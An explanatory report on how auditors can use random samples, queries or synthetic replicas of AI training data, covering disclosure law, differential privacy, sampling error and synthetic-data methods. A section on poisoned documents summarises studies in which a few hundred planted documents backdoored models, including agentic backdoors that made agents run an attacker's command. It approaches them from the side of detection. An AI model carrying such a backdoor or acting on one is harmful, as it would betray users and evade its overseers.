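# Whether synthetic or sampled training data can support real audits of model behaviour

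## What do auditors want from training data, and what are they given instead?

An AI audit is a structured examination of a model, or of how its developer built it, against a standard of safety, fairness or legality. Auditors come from outside the developer, the organisation that trained the model. Most of them test the model itself by asking it questions and judging the answers. But a language model learns most of its behaviour from text, so a suspicious answer soon leads auditors to ask about the training data, which developers rarely let outsiders see.

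In a hypothetical audit, an auditor tests a chatbot with questions that parents of sick children ask, and finds that it sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. The auditor suspects that the model learned this from old forum posts, and asks for the training data. The developer refuses, but offers either a random 1% of the documents or a synthetic replica, which is a set of artificial documents generated to imitate the statistical properties of the real ones. Whether either offer is useful depends on what the auditor wants to know.

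### How a corpus becomes a model, and why developers keep it closed

The corpus is all the data a developer uses to train a model: web pages, books, computer code, licensed archives, users' conversations, and text from other models. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After repeating this across a vast body of text, the developer trains the model further on smaller collections, such as example answers that people wrote and ratings of the model's own answers. These collections are also part of the corpus, and the bad dose could have come in at either stage. Training produces a file of weights with no index of the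 documents behind it, so the auditor cannot look up the forum post in the model.

Developers have several reasons for withholding the corpus. Scraped pages and users' conversations contain personal information, and developers argue that their choice and mixture of sources is a trade secret. Material shared with an auditor could also leak to competitors or to people who would misuse it. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright lawsuits have rewarded developers for keeping quiet about what they collected. This last motive deserves less sympathy than the others, since copyright holders' complaints are among the things an audit might check.

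### The argument over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the starting point for much of the present debate, sorts auditors' access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights and the intermediate values it computes, and can train it further. Grey-box access lies in between; the auditor might see, for instance, the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as code, documentation, internal test results and the training data. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had only black-box access and a few documents.

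In Casper and colleagues' breakdown of audit techniques, an auditor with complete white-box access still cannot evaluate the training data. Access to the weights and access to the data are separate, and a regulator can grant extensive access to one without granting access to the other.

Casper and colleagues say auditors can use training data to trace a fault to its source, look for poisoned documents (planted to make the model misbehave when its input contains a trigger), check for copyrighted works, and find out whether the developer trained on the questions of a test that the model later passed. Their best evidence comes from researchers who searched widely used training datasets directly and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. These findings support full access, but they don't show how much of the same material the researchers would have found in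 a sample or a replica.

Google took the opposite position in 2021, when it lobbied on a draft of the EU's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google may have been right about performance in the narrow sense, because the way to find out how often a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose is to ask it many times. But its answers don't reveal which training data led to the recommendation, or what else the model learned from that data.

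### What a developer can offer

Developers can give auditors several substitutes for the full corpus. A public summary reveals the least, because it describes the sources only in general terms. Aggregate statistics reveal more. The developer computes them over the whole corpus, for example by counting the documents that mention the painkiller, but releases no text. A synthetic replica contains artificial documents that the auditor can read and count. Mock data are cruder, since they share only the format of the real records, and are used for writing and testing code. A sample consists of real documents from the corpus, chosen at random unless otherwise noted.

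The auditor may instead write a query, a search or a small program, which the developer runs on the real corpus and returns the result. Casper and colleagues mention a proposal of this kind, in which auditors first develop their tests on mock versions of the model and data. The last option is full access, which need not mean that the corpus leaves the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities on site, and to financial auditors, who work under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules.

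The order is rough, because a query over the whole corpus can find a single forum post that a 1% sample would miss 99 times in 100, even if whoever wrote the query never reads another line of the data. With every substitute, the auditor has to trust that the developer didn't supply the wrong data, deliberately or by mistake.

Orr raises a different objection, that even full access to a dataset gives little insight into why the developer chose its contents or how anybody could have contested the choice. For example, developers run their own web crawlers, and outsiders do not know how these rank the pages to collect. Orr cites research in which such rankings favoured older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A finished corpus contains no record of the pages that the crawler never reached. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian,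 2026) proposes a partial remedy, a tamper-evident log in which the developer records sources, filtering rules and approvals during the work. Such a log would help with Orr's question, but auditors would still need to see the documents.

### Differential privacy

Even statistics can reveal what a document contains. Suppose a developer publishes the exact number of documents that mention both a certain patient and a certain drug, then deletes one document and publishes the new number. If the count drops by one, anyone who knows which document was deleted can tell that it mentioned both.

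Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this. Let M be the procedure that turns data into a published output, with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. M is differentially private with privacy budget ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

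Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, and a reader of the output can hardly tell whether the record was there. With ε = 10, it is about 22,000, which guarantees almost no privacy. ε is called a "budget" because it adds up across releases. Two releases at 0.1 each use up 0.2, so an auditor who keeps asking questions eventually reaches the limit.

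Suppose that, in the painkiller case, 40 documents in the corpus recommend the dangerous dose. Adding or removing one document changes this count by at most 1, so the developer can meet the definition by adding random noise to the count from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical peak around zero whose height falls by a factor of e^ε with every step of 1 to either side. Shifting the peak by 1 changes the probability of any result by no more than that factor, as the definition requires. At ε = 0.1 the noise lies within 30 of zero about 95% of the time, so the auditor would probably receive a figure between 10 and 70. If the true count were 40,000, noise of that size would change it by less than 0.1%. The noise therefore distorts small counts proportionally much more than large ones, which is a problem because the auditor may be worried about only a handful of documents.

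### Five kinds of question

Audit questions about training data fall into five kinds, and the painkiller case can supply an example of each.

1. How common is something? The auditor may want to know what share of the medical documents recommend too high a dose.
2. Is a rare item present? There may be a few poisoned documents somewhere in the corpus, or the questions from the very safety test that the developer advertises. Here "yes" takes one find, while "no" takes a search of everything.
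3. Did the developer use a given text? The auditor has a particular forum thread in hand and wants to know whether it went into the training.
4. What caused a behaviour? The thread may well be in the corpus and still be innocent, if the model got the dose from a badly translated leaflet.
5. Does the model treat groups differently? It might give the dangerous dose more often to parents who write in Spanish. Checking this takes records that include language, sex or ethnicity, often the most sensitive details in the data.

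For several of these questions, the auditor wants a yes or no, but the test will produce a score. A test for the third kind of question might give higher scores to texts that the model seems to have seen before. Researchers usually grade such a test by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three posts from the corpus score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two posts from elsewhere score 0.5 and 0.3. The corpus post scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Even with an AUC of 0.83, any threshold low enough to catch the corpus post at 0.4 would also wrongly flag the outside post at 0.5. An auditor who wants to claim that the model has seen a particular text therefore also needs to know the test's false alarm rate.

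### What the law provides

Since 1 January 2026 California has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings. Orr finds the first summaries vague. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, listed publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but copyright holders cannot tell from this whether their work was included. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is nevertheless challenging the law as a forced disclosure of trade secrets. A federal judge declined to block enforcement against the company, and by 28 November 2026 the appeal court had published no decision.

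The EU's AI Act asks for more, requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets they used for a given type of content. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by volume of content. For commercially licensed data, they need only state that they have some and whether it is text, images or something else. The Commission does not require them to disclose the exact mix of sources or the individual works, and cites trade secrets as a reason.

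This gives the auditor in the painkiller case only a possible lead. If the forum was a big enough source, its domain will be on the list, but the list will not show how many of its posts the developer used or which ones survived filtering. The size of the corpus will not help much either, because providers report it in one of three bands, and the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Even if an auditor learned that the corpus contained 5,000 bad posts, they could not work out what share that was to within a factor of several thousand. The Commission will not settle whether a provider used a particular text, because its AI Office checks the summaries without assessing individual works.

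Providers have been slow to publish even this much. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI, and a similar but sparser document from Microsoft. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Enforcement had not yet begun, and the deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 is August 2027. Bria AI's summary earned an A for usefulness, although it describes only licensed data, about which the form asks very little. A good grade means that the provider filled in the form well, but an auditor may still learn almost nothing from the summary.

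The AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty and reports that one line of inquiry concerned copyright and missing summaries.

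The Commission can demand more than the summary. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it may ask a provider for documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the AI Office may evaluate the model under *Article 92*, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. In July 2026, the Commission specified in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* that it can demand access to the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also order the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

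In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is the fullest kind of white-box access. The regulation does not mention training data, but its list is open-ended and some employees can presumably read the corpus, so the wording may cover it. The Commission could also try to obtain the data through Article 91. The Act is more explicit about high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Article 74, as worded before this year's amendments, gives national market surveillance authorities full access to the training, validation and testing datasets where their task requires it, by remote connection if necessary. Massa, Grech and Scicluna of the law firm WH Partners note that the amendments postpone various key requirements of the Act until December 2027, which may delay the first use of that power.

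All these powers belong to public authorities and the experts they appoint. A university group, charity or private audit firm without such an appointment can read the public summary but must negotiate for anything more. The Californian and European summary requirements don't entitle it to a sample, a replica or a query, so the developer can choose which of these to offer, if any.

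## What can a random sample show about a corpus?

A random sample is good at measuring how common something is, and it needs fewer documents for this than most people would guess. Suppose that the developer in the painkiller case hands over a random selection of the medical documents in its corpus. The auditor reads n of them and finds that a share p̂ recommend too high a dose. A different selection would have given a slightly different share, but in about 95 of every 100 selections the true share lies within

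p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

This range is the 95% confidence interval. If 40 out of 1,000 documents recommend the dose, p̂ is 4% and the interval runs from 2.8% to 5.2%. Halving its width takes four times as many documents.

The formula for the margin of error does not include the size of the corpus. If 4% of the documents recommend the dose, each one the auditor draws has a 4% chance of doing so, whether the corpus holds a million documents or a trillion. The *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) gives 385 documents as the sample needed for a margin of ±5 percentage points when comparing candidate corpora for a small language model by eye. Corpora a thousand times larger would have needed the same number.

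Corpus size noticeably affects the width of the confidence interval only if the sample is a sizeable fraction f of the corpus, because the width is multiplied by √(1 − f). *Governance by Evidence* (2025) had people check 1,000 of 19,405 research records that software had classified. At about 5% of the records, the correction narrows the widest possible margin only from ±3.1 to ±3.0 percentage points.

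### Labelling errors

If a language model does the reading, the auditor can use a sample so large that the sampling error almost vanishes. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had GPT-4 Omni label a million pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered datasets made from it. The model labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages, 2.1% of the C4 pages and 3.9% of the FineWeb pages as toxic. The sampling margin on the Common Crawl figure is only ±0.04 percentage points.

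The labels are less reliable. On 491 pages that experts had also judged, 87% of the pages the model labelled toxic were toxic, and the model caught 79% of the toxic pages. If those rates held for the whole sample, the true share in Common Crawl would be 4.1% × 0.87/0.79, or about 4.5%. This correction of about 0.4 percentage points is ten times the sampling margin. But the rates may not hold, because Mendu and colleagues chose the 491 pages to cover every kind of harm. Harmful pages are much rarer in a random sample, so a larger share of the pages labelled toxic could be false positives.

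*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that a classifier rated 4.7% of the distinct documents in part of Dolma 3, the public corpus behind the open model Olmo 3, as harmful, meaning a score of 3 or more. On a second annotation, 85% of the documents with a score of 3 and 98% of those with a score of 4 received a lower score. The 4.7% figure is therefore probably far too high, and a larger sample would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

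The auditor can correct the estimate for the machine's errors by having people check a second, smaller random sample of its labels, including documents it marked as harmless. In *Governance by Evidence*, a human check reduced one set of machine-made counts to about 42% of their original size.

In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared samples of Chinese web text with the full data. They looked for traces of pornography, gambling and other spam by counting which tokens occurred and sorting them into categories. A 0.25% sample gave the categories' shares with a weighted average relative error of 4.25%, so a share of 20% might come out as 19% or 21%. This is accurate enough for most purposes, since spam made up anywhere from 0.5% to 83% of the longer Chinese tokens in the eleven public corpora they then audited. But the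 same sample contained only 77% of the distinct tokens found in the full data, so a small sample can describe the common contents of a corpus well and still miss many of the rare ones.

### Finding rare documents

Suppose that the corpus contains k documents of the kind the auditor is looking for, and that the sample is a random fraction f of the corpus. The sample misses any given one of them with probability 1 − f, and misses all k with probability (1 − f)^k. It therefore contains at least one with probability

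1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 40 forum posts recommend the dangerous dose, a 1% sample of the corpus has a 33% chance of containing any of them.

The same formula can be used to work out what an auditor can conclude from a search that finds nothing. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out every k that would have left less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. Setting (1 − f)^k equal to 0.05 gives k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). For small f, this is about 3/f, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − f) is about −f. If a 1% sample contains no matching documents, the auditor can rule out only totals above about 300 in the whole corpus. All 40 forum posts could easily be in the other 99%.

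If a random sample of n documents contains no hits, the rule of three excludes, with about 95% confidence, a share of hits above 3/n in the corpus. A sample can therefore detect rarer problems than its margin of error suggests. *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for AI agents, reports a manual check of 2,000 translated items with a margin of ±2.2 points. It concludes that the check would almost certainly have revealed any systematic error affecting more than about 2% of the items. This understates what the check could detect, because 2,000 items have a 95% chance of including at least one instance of an error that affects only 0.15%.

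In a corpus of billions of documents, though, a tiny share can still be a lot of text. A random sample of a million documents with no hits puts the share below three in a million. The final training mix described in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 3.87 billion documents, so up to about 11,600 of them could still be hits. The size of the corpus therefore hardly affects how well a sample measures a share, but it greatly affects whether the sample can rule out a fixed number of documents. *On sampling from data with duplicate records* (2020) cites a related result that the sample must grow in proportion to the data to estimate reliably how often a rare record occurs.

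### Poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, that a few hundred documents among billions can be enough to change a model's behaviour. They trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest run, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

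The table applies the formulas to 250 poisoned documents in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's.

| Sample | Documents in the sample | Poisoned documents expected | Chance of at least one | No hits excludes more than about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 387,000 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.9 million | 0.25 | 22% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 39 million | 2.5 | 92% | 300 |
| 10% | 387 million | 25 | almost 100% | 30 |

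For a 95% chance of getting at least one, the auditor needs about 1.2% of the corpus, or 46 million documents.

An auditor also has to find the poisoned documents in the sample. A 1% sample would contain two or three of them among 39 million documents, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot simply search for it. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000 would produce 39,000 false alarms. Real filters can do worse on rare material. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports a second check of 975 documents that the classifier had put in its most severe class. The check confirmed that rating for 2.7% of them and found 61% benign, including source code and safety data sheets.

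The search is also weaker if the auditor recognises only a fraction r of the poisoned documents in the sample, because f × r then replaces f in both formulas. With r at one half, the chance of finding a poisoned document in a 1% sample falls from 92% to 71%, and a search that finds none rules out only the presence of more than about 600 poisoned documents in the corpus.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish attack before the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the figure of 250 cannot be treated as universal. In related experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on well-behaved answers removed most or nearly all of the effect.

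Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested their models after all the later stages of training. Their attack was also more ambitious, because it aimed to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in five runs. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, and with 50,000, it worked on 0.6% to 20.8%, depending on the model. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the corpus, the largest models, with 4 billion weights, ran the command on 93% of prompts with one kind of trigger and about 10% with another.

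Hu and colleagues did each of the runs with fewer documents only once, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. At the 0.1% rate, results from three repetitions of one set-up ranged from 3.8% to 20%. Still, 250 documents were clearly not enough for this behaviour, and sampling works much better against attacks that need more documents. A 0.1% sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one of 2,500 documents, and even a 0.01% sample would almost certainly contain some of 50,000. But an auditor doesn't know in advance which behaviour an attacker wanted, and should probably plan for the smaller number of documents.

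The collections for later training stages are much smaller, so they need a different approach. When Souly and colleagues poisoned some of the examples used to train OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time, whether the collection held 1,000 examples or 100,000. A 1% sample of 100,000 examples has only a 60% chance of containing at least one of 90 poisoned ones. The auditor should ask for the whole collection instead, since software can search 100,000 examples easily and a small team could read them all.

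### Clusters and duplicates

The formulas assume that the developer picked each document separately. In practice, developers store a corpus in large files, and handing over a few whole files is easier than picking individual documents from all of them. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one website and the developer sampled 1% of websites, the chance of catching any would be 1% instead of 92%.

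Clusters also widen the confidence interval for a share, because pages from one site resemble each other and the hundredth page adds little to the first 99. For clusters of m documents each, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ measures how alike documents in the same cluster are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. Take 1,000 websites with 100 pages each, and let ρ be 0.2. The factor is 20.8, so these 100,000 pages contain about as much information as 4,800 pages picked one by one.

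How much this matters depends on how the developer arranged the files. Zhang and colleagues read from the beginning of the data until they had enough. In a comparison on Common Crawl text, this was 22 times faster than random selection and just as accurate, with an error of 2.57% against 2.65%. Neighbouring pages in that data apparently had little in common. But in a corpus sorted by source, the first 1% might be entirely computer code.

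Another problem is that a random sample hides duplicates. If a document occurs twice in the corpus, a 1% sample has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing both copies (0.01 × 0.01). *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) demonstrates this with a simulated dataset of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurs 100 times. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document appeared unique. Most documents did not appear repeatedly until the sample reached around 1 trillion tokens, 5% of the total.

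Real corpora contain many duplicates. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted 139 million documents with at least one exact copy in The Pile, a public corpus. The Olmo 3 team found that 67% of its filtered web pages were exact duplicates. After removing those, it discarded 23% of the remaining pages as near-duplicates, such as the same article under a different site's header. An auditor with a small sample would have noticed little of this duplication. The easiest solution is for the developer to count the copies of each sampled document in the whole corpus and supply that number with the text.

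A random sample is more likely to include a particular text if the corpus has many copies of it. If the corpus contains 100 copies of a leaflet with the wrong dose, a 1% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one. That chance falls to 1% if the developer removed duplicates before drawing the sample.

### Strata

An auditor who knows roughly where to look can do much better with a stratified sample than with a plain random one. The developer divides the corpus into groups, called strata, for example by source, language or topic, and draws a separate random sample from each. Many developers already have suitable labels. The Olmo 3 team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, which makes 480 strata.

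Suppose that medical forums make up 0.1% of a corpus of 3.87 billion documents, and that all 40 posts with the dangerous dose are among them. A random sample of 387,000 documents from the whole corpus would have a 0.4% chance of including at least one of the 40. A sample of the same size from only the medical forums would cover 10% of that stratum and raise the chance to 98.5%. But this benefit depends on correct labels. If the developer's software had filed the posts under "parenting", the auditor would find none in the medical stratum and might wrongly conclude that the corpus had none, which is a reason to draw part of the sample from the rest of the corpus.

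A sample that favours some strata no longer resembles the corpus, and the auditor has to correct for this. The estimate for the whole corpus is

p̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + …,

where W₁ is the first stratum's share of the corpus and p̂₁ is the share of hits in the sample from it. Say the auditor draws equal numbers from the medical forums and from everything else, and finds the dangerous dose in 5% of the forum posts and 0.01% of the other documents. Simply pooling the two samples would give 2.5%. The correct estimate is 0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0.01%, or 0.015%. Comparisons between groups of people benefit from the same technique, since the developer can draw extra records from a small group.

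### Repetition in training

Even a perfect sample of the stored documents can misrepresent what the model learned from, because developers show some documents to the model several times and leave others out. In Olmo 3, computer code made up about 1.5% of the tokens in the pool of collected data but 6.9% of the final mix. The share of a collection of mathematical web pages rose from 0.4% to 2.6%. An auditor with a random sample of the pool would have underestimated the share of code almost fivefold and that of the mathematical pages roughly sevenfold.

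Repetition also varies within a source. The Olmo 3 team repeated web pages according to their quality scores, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scheme with twenty quality levels. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, describes weighting documents by the number of copies found on the web instead. A document with two to five copies got a weight of 3, and one with more than 1,000 copies got a weight of 10.

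If the developer discloses how often the model saw each sampled document, the auditor can weight the documents by that number. For example, in a sample of 1,000 documents of similar length, the model might have seen 800 once and 200 five times. The auditor finds the dangerous dose in 40 of the 800 and in 2 of the 200. Unweighted, that is 42 in 1,000, or 4.2%. Weighted by repetition, it is (40 + 2 × 5) / (800 + 200 × 5) = 50 / 1,800, or 2.8%. If the documents differ in length, the auditor also needs to multiply each weight by the document's number of tokens, to get the share of the text the model read that comes from documents with the dose.

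Weighting reduces precision, because a few heavily repeated documents now dominate the result. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,800² / 5,800, so the 1,000 documents give only about as much precision as 560 equally weighted ones.

Repetition could also make poisoned documents harder to find by sampling. If training on one document seven times affected a model as much as training on seven different ones, 36 poisoned documents, each repeated seven times, could replace 250 different ones. A 1% sample from a list without repeats would then have only a 30% chance of containing any of the 36.

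## Which statistical results survive when real records are replaced by synthetic ones?

Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of synthetic replicas comes from official statistics, where the data are tables with one row per person or business and one column per variable. AI developers keep tables too. In the painkiller case, the developer might have a log with one row per conversation with a parent, and columns for the parent's language and whether the chatbot recommended the dangerous dose.

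### From Rubin's proposal to official use

The statistician Donald Rubin proposed synthetic data in 1993, having earlier developed multiple imputation, a way of filling gaps in a survey. A statistical model predicts each missing answer from the available ones, with some randomness, and the statistician repeats this several times to see how much the results depend on the guesses. *30 Years of Synthetic Data* (Drechsler and Haensch, 2024) recounts that Rubin suggested treating the answers of everyone the survey had not interviewed as missing. The agency would fill in answers for the whole population and publish random samples of the result. These are fully synthetic data, in which no row belongs to a real respondent. In the same year, Roderick Little suggested that agencies replace only the values that are sensitive or could identify somebody, such as very high incomes, which produces partially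 synthetic data.

Reiter's *Synthetic Data* calls Rubin's idea a "radical proposal", and most people in the field at first expected that no agency would carry it out. The US Federal Reserve Board was the first to try the partial version, in 1997, when it replaced risky dollar amounts in its survey of household finances. In 2007 the US Census Bureau released a far more ambitious file, the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which links a survey of incomes and benefits to tax and social security records. The Bureau replaced almost all of the file's more than 600 variables.

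*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) cites researchers, companies and standards bodies that present synthetic data as a drop-in replacement with the full analytical value of the original. Statistical agencies are more cautious. *It does what it says on the tin* (Raab, 2026) finds that they have released few synthetic files outside secure facilities, apart from those meant only for writing code. Two of the British files released this way, on cancer and on primary care, come with extensive warnings that results may differ from those obtained with the real data.

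According to *The shortcomings of synthetic census microdata* (Ruggles, 2025), the Census Bureau wants to replace the public records from its American Community Survey with fully synthetic ones. Ruggles accepts that the Bureau has valid concerns about confidentiality, but would prefer that it address any serious weaknesses it finds with targeted protections that do less damage to the data.

### How to make a synthetic table

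The usual method replaces one column at a time. It relies on a rule of probability, that the joint distribution of several variables is a product of simpler ones:

f(A, B, C) = f(A) × f(B given A) × f(C given A and B).

In *Data Privacy Protection and Utility Preservation through Bayesian Data Synthesis*, Guo and Hu (2022) applied the method to 10,000 Airbnb listings in New York. They kept each listing's borough, room type and number of reviews, and replaced its price and the number of days it was available. They first fitted a model that predicts the available days from the three real columns, and used it to draw a new number of days for every listing. They then fitted a model that predicts the price from the same columns and the real days. When they drew the new prices, they used the synthetic days instead of the real ones, so that the two new values for each listing would be consistent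 with each other. They repeated the drawing to produce 20 copies of the table.

Errors accumulate from one column to the next, and the synthetic price was less accurate than the synthetic days. Hu and Bowen (2023) note in *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* that columns synthesized early usually keep more of the original information, so agencies can start with the variables they consider most important.

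The model for each column can be a regression, which is a formula with a coefficient for every predictor, or a decision tree. A tree uses yes-or-no questions to split the records into ever smaller groups, then draws a value from the matching group. Trees can capture combinations of predictors that nobody thought to put in a formula, but they also create a privacy risk because they sometimes reproduce a real record exactly.

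### Why agencies release several copies

Each synthetic value is a random draw, so generating the table again would give slightly different results. An auditor with only one version cannot see how large these differences are.

Suppose that the log in the painkiller case has 1,000 conversations. The developer keeps the language column, replaces the dose column and releases five copies. In these, the chatbot recommends the dangerous dose in 9.1%, 11.2%, 10.3%, 8.8% and 10.6% of conversations. The auditor's estimate is the average, 10.0%. For partially synthetic data, the variance of that estimate is

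T = v̄ + b/m,

where m is the number of copies, v̄ is the average of the variances that the auditor calculates within each copy in the ordinary way, and b is the variance between the copies' estimates. Here v̄ is 0.90 and b is 1.04 (in squared percentage points), so T is 0.90 + 1.04/5, or about 1.11. The 95% confidence interval is 10.0% ± 2.1 points. The rule divides b by m because averaging over five copies cancels most of the noise from the drawing.

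An auditor who had only the second copy, and treated it as real data, would report 11.2% ± 2.0 points, a margin that is too small. Drechsler and Haensch give a formula that works even for a single copy, provided that the maker replaced every column and kept the same number of rows. The variance for m copies is then about v̄ × (1 + 1/m), so with one copy it is twice v̄, and the margin should be about ±2.8 points. A second copy reduces the variance by a quarter, and adding more can at most halve it. Jackson, Mitra and colleagues (2022) point out in *On integrating the number of synthetic data sets m* that every additional copy also makes it easier to work out facts about real people, so agencies have a reason to release few.

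Rubin's original design needs a different rule. Each copy in that design is a new sample from an invented population, so the differences between copies already include sampling variation, and the rule subtracts it: T = (1 + 1/m) × b − v̄. In the example, this rule would give 0.34, less than a third of the correct variance. It can even give a negative number. Hu and Bowen warn that people often confuse the two cases, because most files now called "fully synthetic" are made column by column and need the rule for partial synthesis. An auditor therefore has to find out how the developer made the file before calculating any margin of error.

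### Only modelled relationships survive

All these rules assume that the models behind the synthetic data are correct. Synthetic data contain the relationships that their maker built into the models, and hardly any others. Suppose the developer's software draws the language and the dose separately, each from its own column of the log. The table compares the real counts with the average counts this method would produce.

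| | Spanish, dangerous dose | Spanish, safe answer | English, dangerous dose | English, safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real log | 80 | 420 | 20 | 480 |
| Synthetic log | 50 | 450 | 50 | 450 |

Both logs have 500 conversations in each language and 100 dangerous recommendations. In the real log, the chatbot gives the dangerous dose to 16% of Spanish-speaking parents and 4% of English-speaking ones, but in the synthetic log the rate is 10% for both. An auditor using the synthetic log would wrongly conclude that language made no difference. More synthetic copies would not help, because they would all give the same wrong answer, and the combining rule would put a narrow interval around it.

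In practice, synthesisers rarely leave out everything, so relationships weaken more often than they disappear. Drechsler and Haensch explain that if the maker omits an important variable from the model for a column, the link between that variable and the column weakens in the synthetic data. *Privacy by design in big data* (2015) concludes that synthetic records are useful only for the statistics and relationships their maker selected at the outset, and that analyses of arbitrary subgroups fail.

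Relationships that involve three or more variables are the easiest to lose. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose mainly to Spanish-speaking parents of babies, and rarely to other Spanish speakers or other parents of babies. If the model that generates the synthetic records has only one coefficient for language and one for the child's age, it will spread the problem across all Spanish speakers and all parents of babies. To preserve the pattern, the model needs an interaction term, which is a separate coefficient for the combination of language and age.

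The usual advice is to use all the other columns as predictors in each column's model, with interactions where possible, because omitting a necessary predictor introduces bias while including an unnecessary one does little harm. But with dozens of variables, regressions this large often become impossible to fit, which is one reason many agencies have turned to decision trees.

Synthetic data built to preserve only the relationships an analyst names beforehand can hide errors in the analyst's model. *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* (Snoke, Raab and colleagues, 2017) warns that if the synthesis follows that model too closely, the data will fit it well whether or not it is right, and a check for further interactions will find none. An auditor who announces a hypothesis in advance may therefore get a file that can't be used to refute or refine it.

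### General utility

General utility is how closely the whole synthetic distribution matches the real one. A common test measures whether a classifier, a model that sorts records into classes, can tell the two apart. The tester puts the real and synthetic rows in one table, labels each row by its origin, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the other columns. For every row i, the classifier then gives a probability p̂ᵢ that the row is synthetic. If half the rows are synthetic and the classifier cannot tell which, all these probabilities will be close to 0.5. The score is the average squared distance from that value,

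pMSE = (1/N) × Σ(p̂ᵢ − c)²,

where N is the total number of rows and c is the share of them that are synthetic. (The abbreviation stands for propensity score mean squared error.) When c is one half, the score runs from 0 to 0.25, and lower is better.

Even a perfect synthesis will not score exactly 0, because it consists of random draws. Snoke and colleagues calculated its average score when the classifier is a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes or no, with k coefficients. For a fully synthetic table with as many rows as the real one, that average is (k − 1)/(8N). Dividing the actual score by this average gives the pMSE ratio, which is about 1 for a correct synthesis and higher for a bad one.

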